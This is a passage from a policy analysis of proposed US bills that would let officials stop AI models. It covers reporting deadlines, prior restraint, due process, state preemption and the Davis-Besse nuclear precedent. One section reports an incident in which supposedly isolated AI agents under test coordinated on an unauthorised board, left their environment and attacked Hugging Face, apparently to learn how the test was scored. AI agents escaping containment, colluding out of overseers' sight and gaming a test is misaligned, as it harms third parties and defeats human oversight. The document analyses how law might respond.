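4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. He can renew it only on fresh findings.
5. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the imminent risk has passed.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised orders, but perhaps not one like June's, because a future Commerce Secretary could cite foreign military intelligence instead of catastrophic risk, as Howard Lutnick did.

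A wrongful stop is usually easier to reverse than a wrongful release, so in a real emergency an order that takes effect immediately seems the better design, if a judge can review it within days. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would take effect immediately, but the bill does not provide for a judge to review them that quickly.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under each text

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined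 the attack. The main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Both House bills followed two days later. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

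But the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during a test. The exemption was probably not a response to the attack, because Lieu's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before the attack became public.

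Homeland Security could argue that the break-in at another company was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had already left theirs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the assigned test, and that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. A judge could reasonably accept either reading.

The definition of a covered company creates more problems. OpenAI had not offered the unreleased model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale only on 9 July, so it earned nothing in 2025. Unless "technology" means OpenAI's whole family of models, the bill could not cover any new model in the year of its release. The department could widen that definition by rule, but the bill doesn't let it change the exemption for testing.

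Even on the widest reading, the department would have acted late. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the power is for a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires the Secretary to find that an incident has already occurred. The company has 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI's 15 days began on 27 June, when staff linked suspicious activity to a test, its report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If they began on 20 July, it would have been due on 4 August.

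The FRONTIER Act fits the event much better because it covers development and internal use, and its emergency power has no exemption for tests. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if nobody was hurt. California's law counts such an incident only if it causes death or injury. If the facts known on 27 June were enough to support that belief, OpenAI would have had to report to the Commerce Department by 30 June, eleven days before the attack. OpenAI could dispute that date because the bill doesn't define loss of control and its staff didn't think at the time that the test had to stop.

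It is less certain whether the Commerce Secretary could then have stopped the tests. He would have needed to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts observes that no recently disclosed AI incident has come close to such harm. But the Secretary only has to show a foreseeable and material risk of it, and hundreds of agents hacking together without supervision might satisfy a cautious official. OpenAI's private verifier could have made that case to him, since it must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours.

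Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have decided the same question. The draft covers a model's use as well as its release, and escape from the developer's control is one of its three causes, but the government would have had to gather its evidence first. The Senate negotiators' power to block a release would not have helped, because nobody was releasing the more dangerous model. An approval rule that applied only at release would have failed for the same reason. A duty of care might have let someone sue OpenAI afterwards for testing the model carelessly, depending on wording that the senators haven't published.

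### Is a stop order a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech that has not yet been published, and courts are especially suspicious of such bans. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A district court held that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed but limited its ruling to source code, which people can read, and the full court later withdrew the panel's opinion. Weights are closer to object code, which the panel's ruling did not cover.

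They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, but they think an approval system would survive if its procedure were fair. The Supreme Court described a fair procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court himself, and prove that the film is unprotected.

Anthropic's draft matches the *Freedman* procedure almost exactly. The FRONTIER Act does not, because up to 45 days could pass before any court could review the evidence for a provisional order. The government would argue that it is stopping a hacking tool rather than an opinion, and that the Court doesn't require the *Freedman* procedure for permit rules that apply regardless of what a speaker says. That argument should succeed if an order is really about hacking. It would be weaker if officials objected to information in a model's answers,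 such as instructions for making a weapon.

During those 45 days, the FRONTIER Act lets courts hear only claims that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It does not clearly allow a claim that the Secretary issued a particular order to punish a developer for its opinions, the kind of claim Anthropic made against the Pentagon. Judges dislike reading a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear the case anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

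### Hearings, compensation and private verifiers

Due process is a smaller obstacle. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it put the public in danger. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act also gives officials five days to reconsider an order, but if they don't respond, the request is denied, so a company might never learn the reasons. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for a hearing, although it gives the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. A court might accept the longer wait because evidence about an AI model is harder to assess than evidence that a mine is unsafe.

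A developer could also claim that an order took its property without compensation, but it would probably lose. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and a final order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 90 days at a time. The Court has also warned owners of commercial goods that new regulation may make those goods worthless. A permanent shutdown of a model that cost billions to train would be harder for the government to defend, and the AI Kill Switch Act's lack of an expiry date could weaken its position.

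Opponents may argue that the triggers are so vague that Congress has handed its own job to an agency. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935, and it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FRONTIER Act should survive such a challenge easily because its triggers specify numbers of deaths and dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act is looser, because a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, which could describe an ordinary software fault. The Senate draft will need a definition of "unsafe". All of these texts would give officials firmer legal authority than they have now, because an express grant from Congress answers the objection that they are claiming a vast power under an old law.

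Mark and Scher worry more that public notice and comment would make regulation too slow. The FRONTIER Act would require notice and comment for every rule and give a new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules.

A law that gives power to private verifiers could be challenged under *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court has since allowed private bodies to help a regulator that stays in charge. The FRONTIER Act seems to meet that condition, because the under secretary would approve each verifier's methods and could revoke its licence, and only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. If Congress let a verifier's finding block a release automatically, the law would be much more likely to lose in court.

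The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may attract firms to a risky business, but it would leave losing a licence as almost the only penalty for careless work.

### The order that nobody issued at Davis-Besse

Officials can hesitate to order a shutdown even when they have the power to do so. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order any American reactor to shut down. After cracks turned up in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel lid at some plants, it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection of its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order in November but never issued it. Instead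 they agreed to let the company wait until 16 February.

In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which wasn't designed for the job, still held back the hot, pressurised water. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also thought the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe would have been enough to act. The commission's chairman disputed these findings. FirstEnergy shared the blame because it had given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections.

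The NRC ordered regular inspections of similar reactor lids in 2003, accepted most of the 51 recommendations of an internal task force, and later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. But it disagreed when Congress's audit office recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, and it did not settle how much evidence its staff should need before they act.

Despite what happened at Davis-Besse, regulators do sometimes use such powers. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after its operators were found asleep on duty, and in June 2026 Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models within days of their release. But corrosion under a reactor lid, as at Davis-Besse, is harder to prove than operators sleeping on duty. An AI model's hidden abilities are similarly hard to prove, and an official who depends on the developer for evidence will be tempted to wait for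 more.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the risk that the Secretary will quietly decide to wait. Verifiers must report an imminent danger to him, and he must tell Congress about each order he issues, but he doesn't have to explain why he ignored a verifier's warning. Requiring him to explain within a few days would make it much harder to wait quietly, and would still leave him free to decide that the verifier was wrong.

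### A ceiling or a floor for the states

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. The word "new" is unfortunate because a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new, although the bill would also stop states from enforcing such rules.

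States would keep some power. Their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million a day. General state laws would still apply, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so California's and Illinois's rules on it should remain in force.

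On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would clearly replace California's 15-day deadline. Courts would have to decide harder comparisons, such as whether New York's fine of up to $3 million for a repeated violation protects people better than a federal fine of $1 million a day.

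Industry wants a single national rulebook for AI. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the question was "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

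The companies' better argument is that developers sell the same model in every state, so duties that differ between states add cost without improving safety much. This argument is weaker for the three laws the bill targets, because they are already very similar.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied at the same debate that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as fraud and children's safety to the states. He also objected to the three-year ban on state rules in a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

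The White House has tried to restrain the states without a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 his staff wrote to Utah's Senate that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the Senate did not pass it. A president can argue that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but an executive order can't override the law by itself. Congress could override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill.

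### Support, opposition and the new Congress

Five advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, back the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act has won over some critics of its June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had accused that draft of replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The consumer group Public Knowledge changed its position after the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law. Others remain cautious, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

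Some lawmakers want to go much further than a shutdown power, which would let a company build whatever it likes until something goes wrong. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress has set up a safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists these alongside more than a dozen other proposals.

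The November elections improved the chances of a law but did not settle its content. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a presidential veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, and that Congress has not agreed on preemption or on which ideas should go into a final bill. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

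Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress. In late November, Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject any federal standard that stops states from going further. Obernolte, whose support makes the FRONTIER Act bipartisan, has not said publicly whether he accepts Trahan's change on state law.
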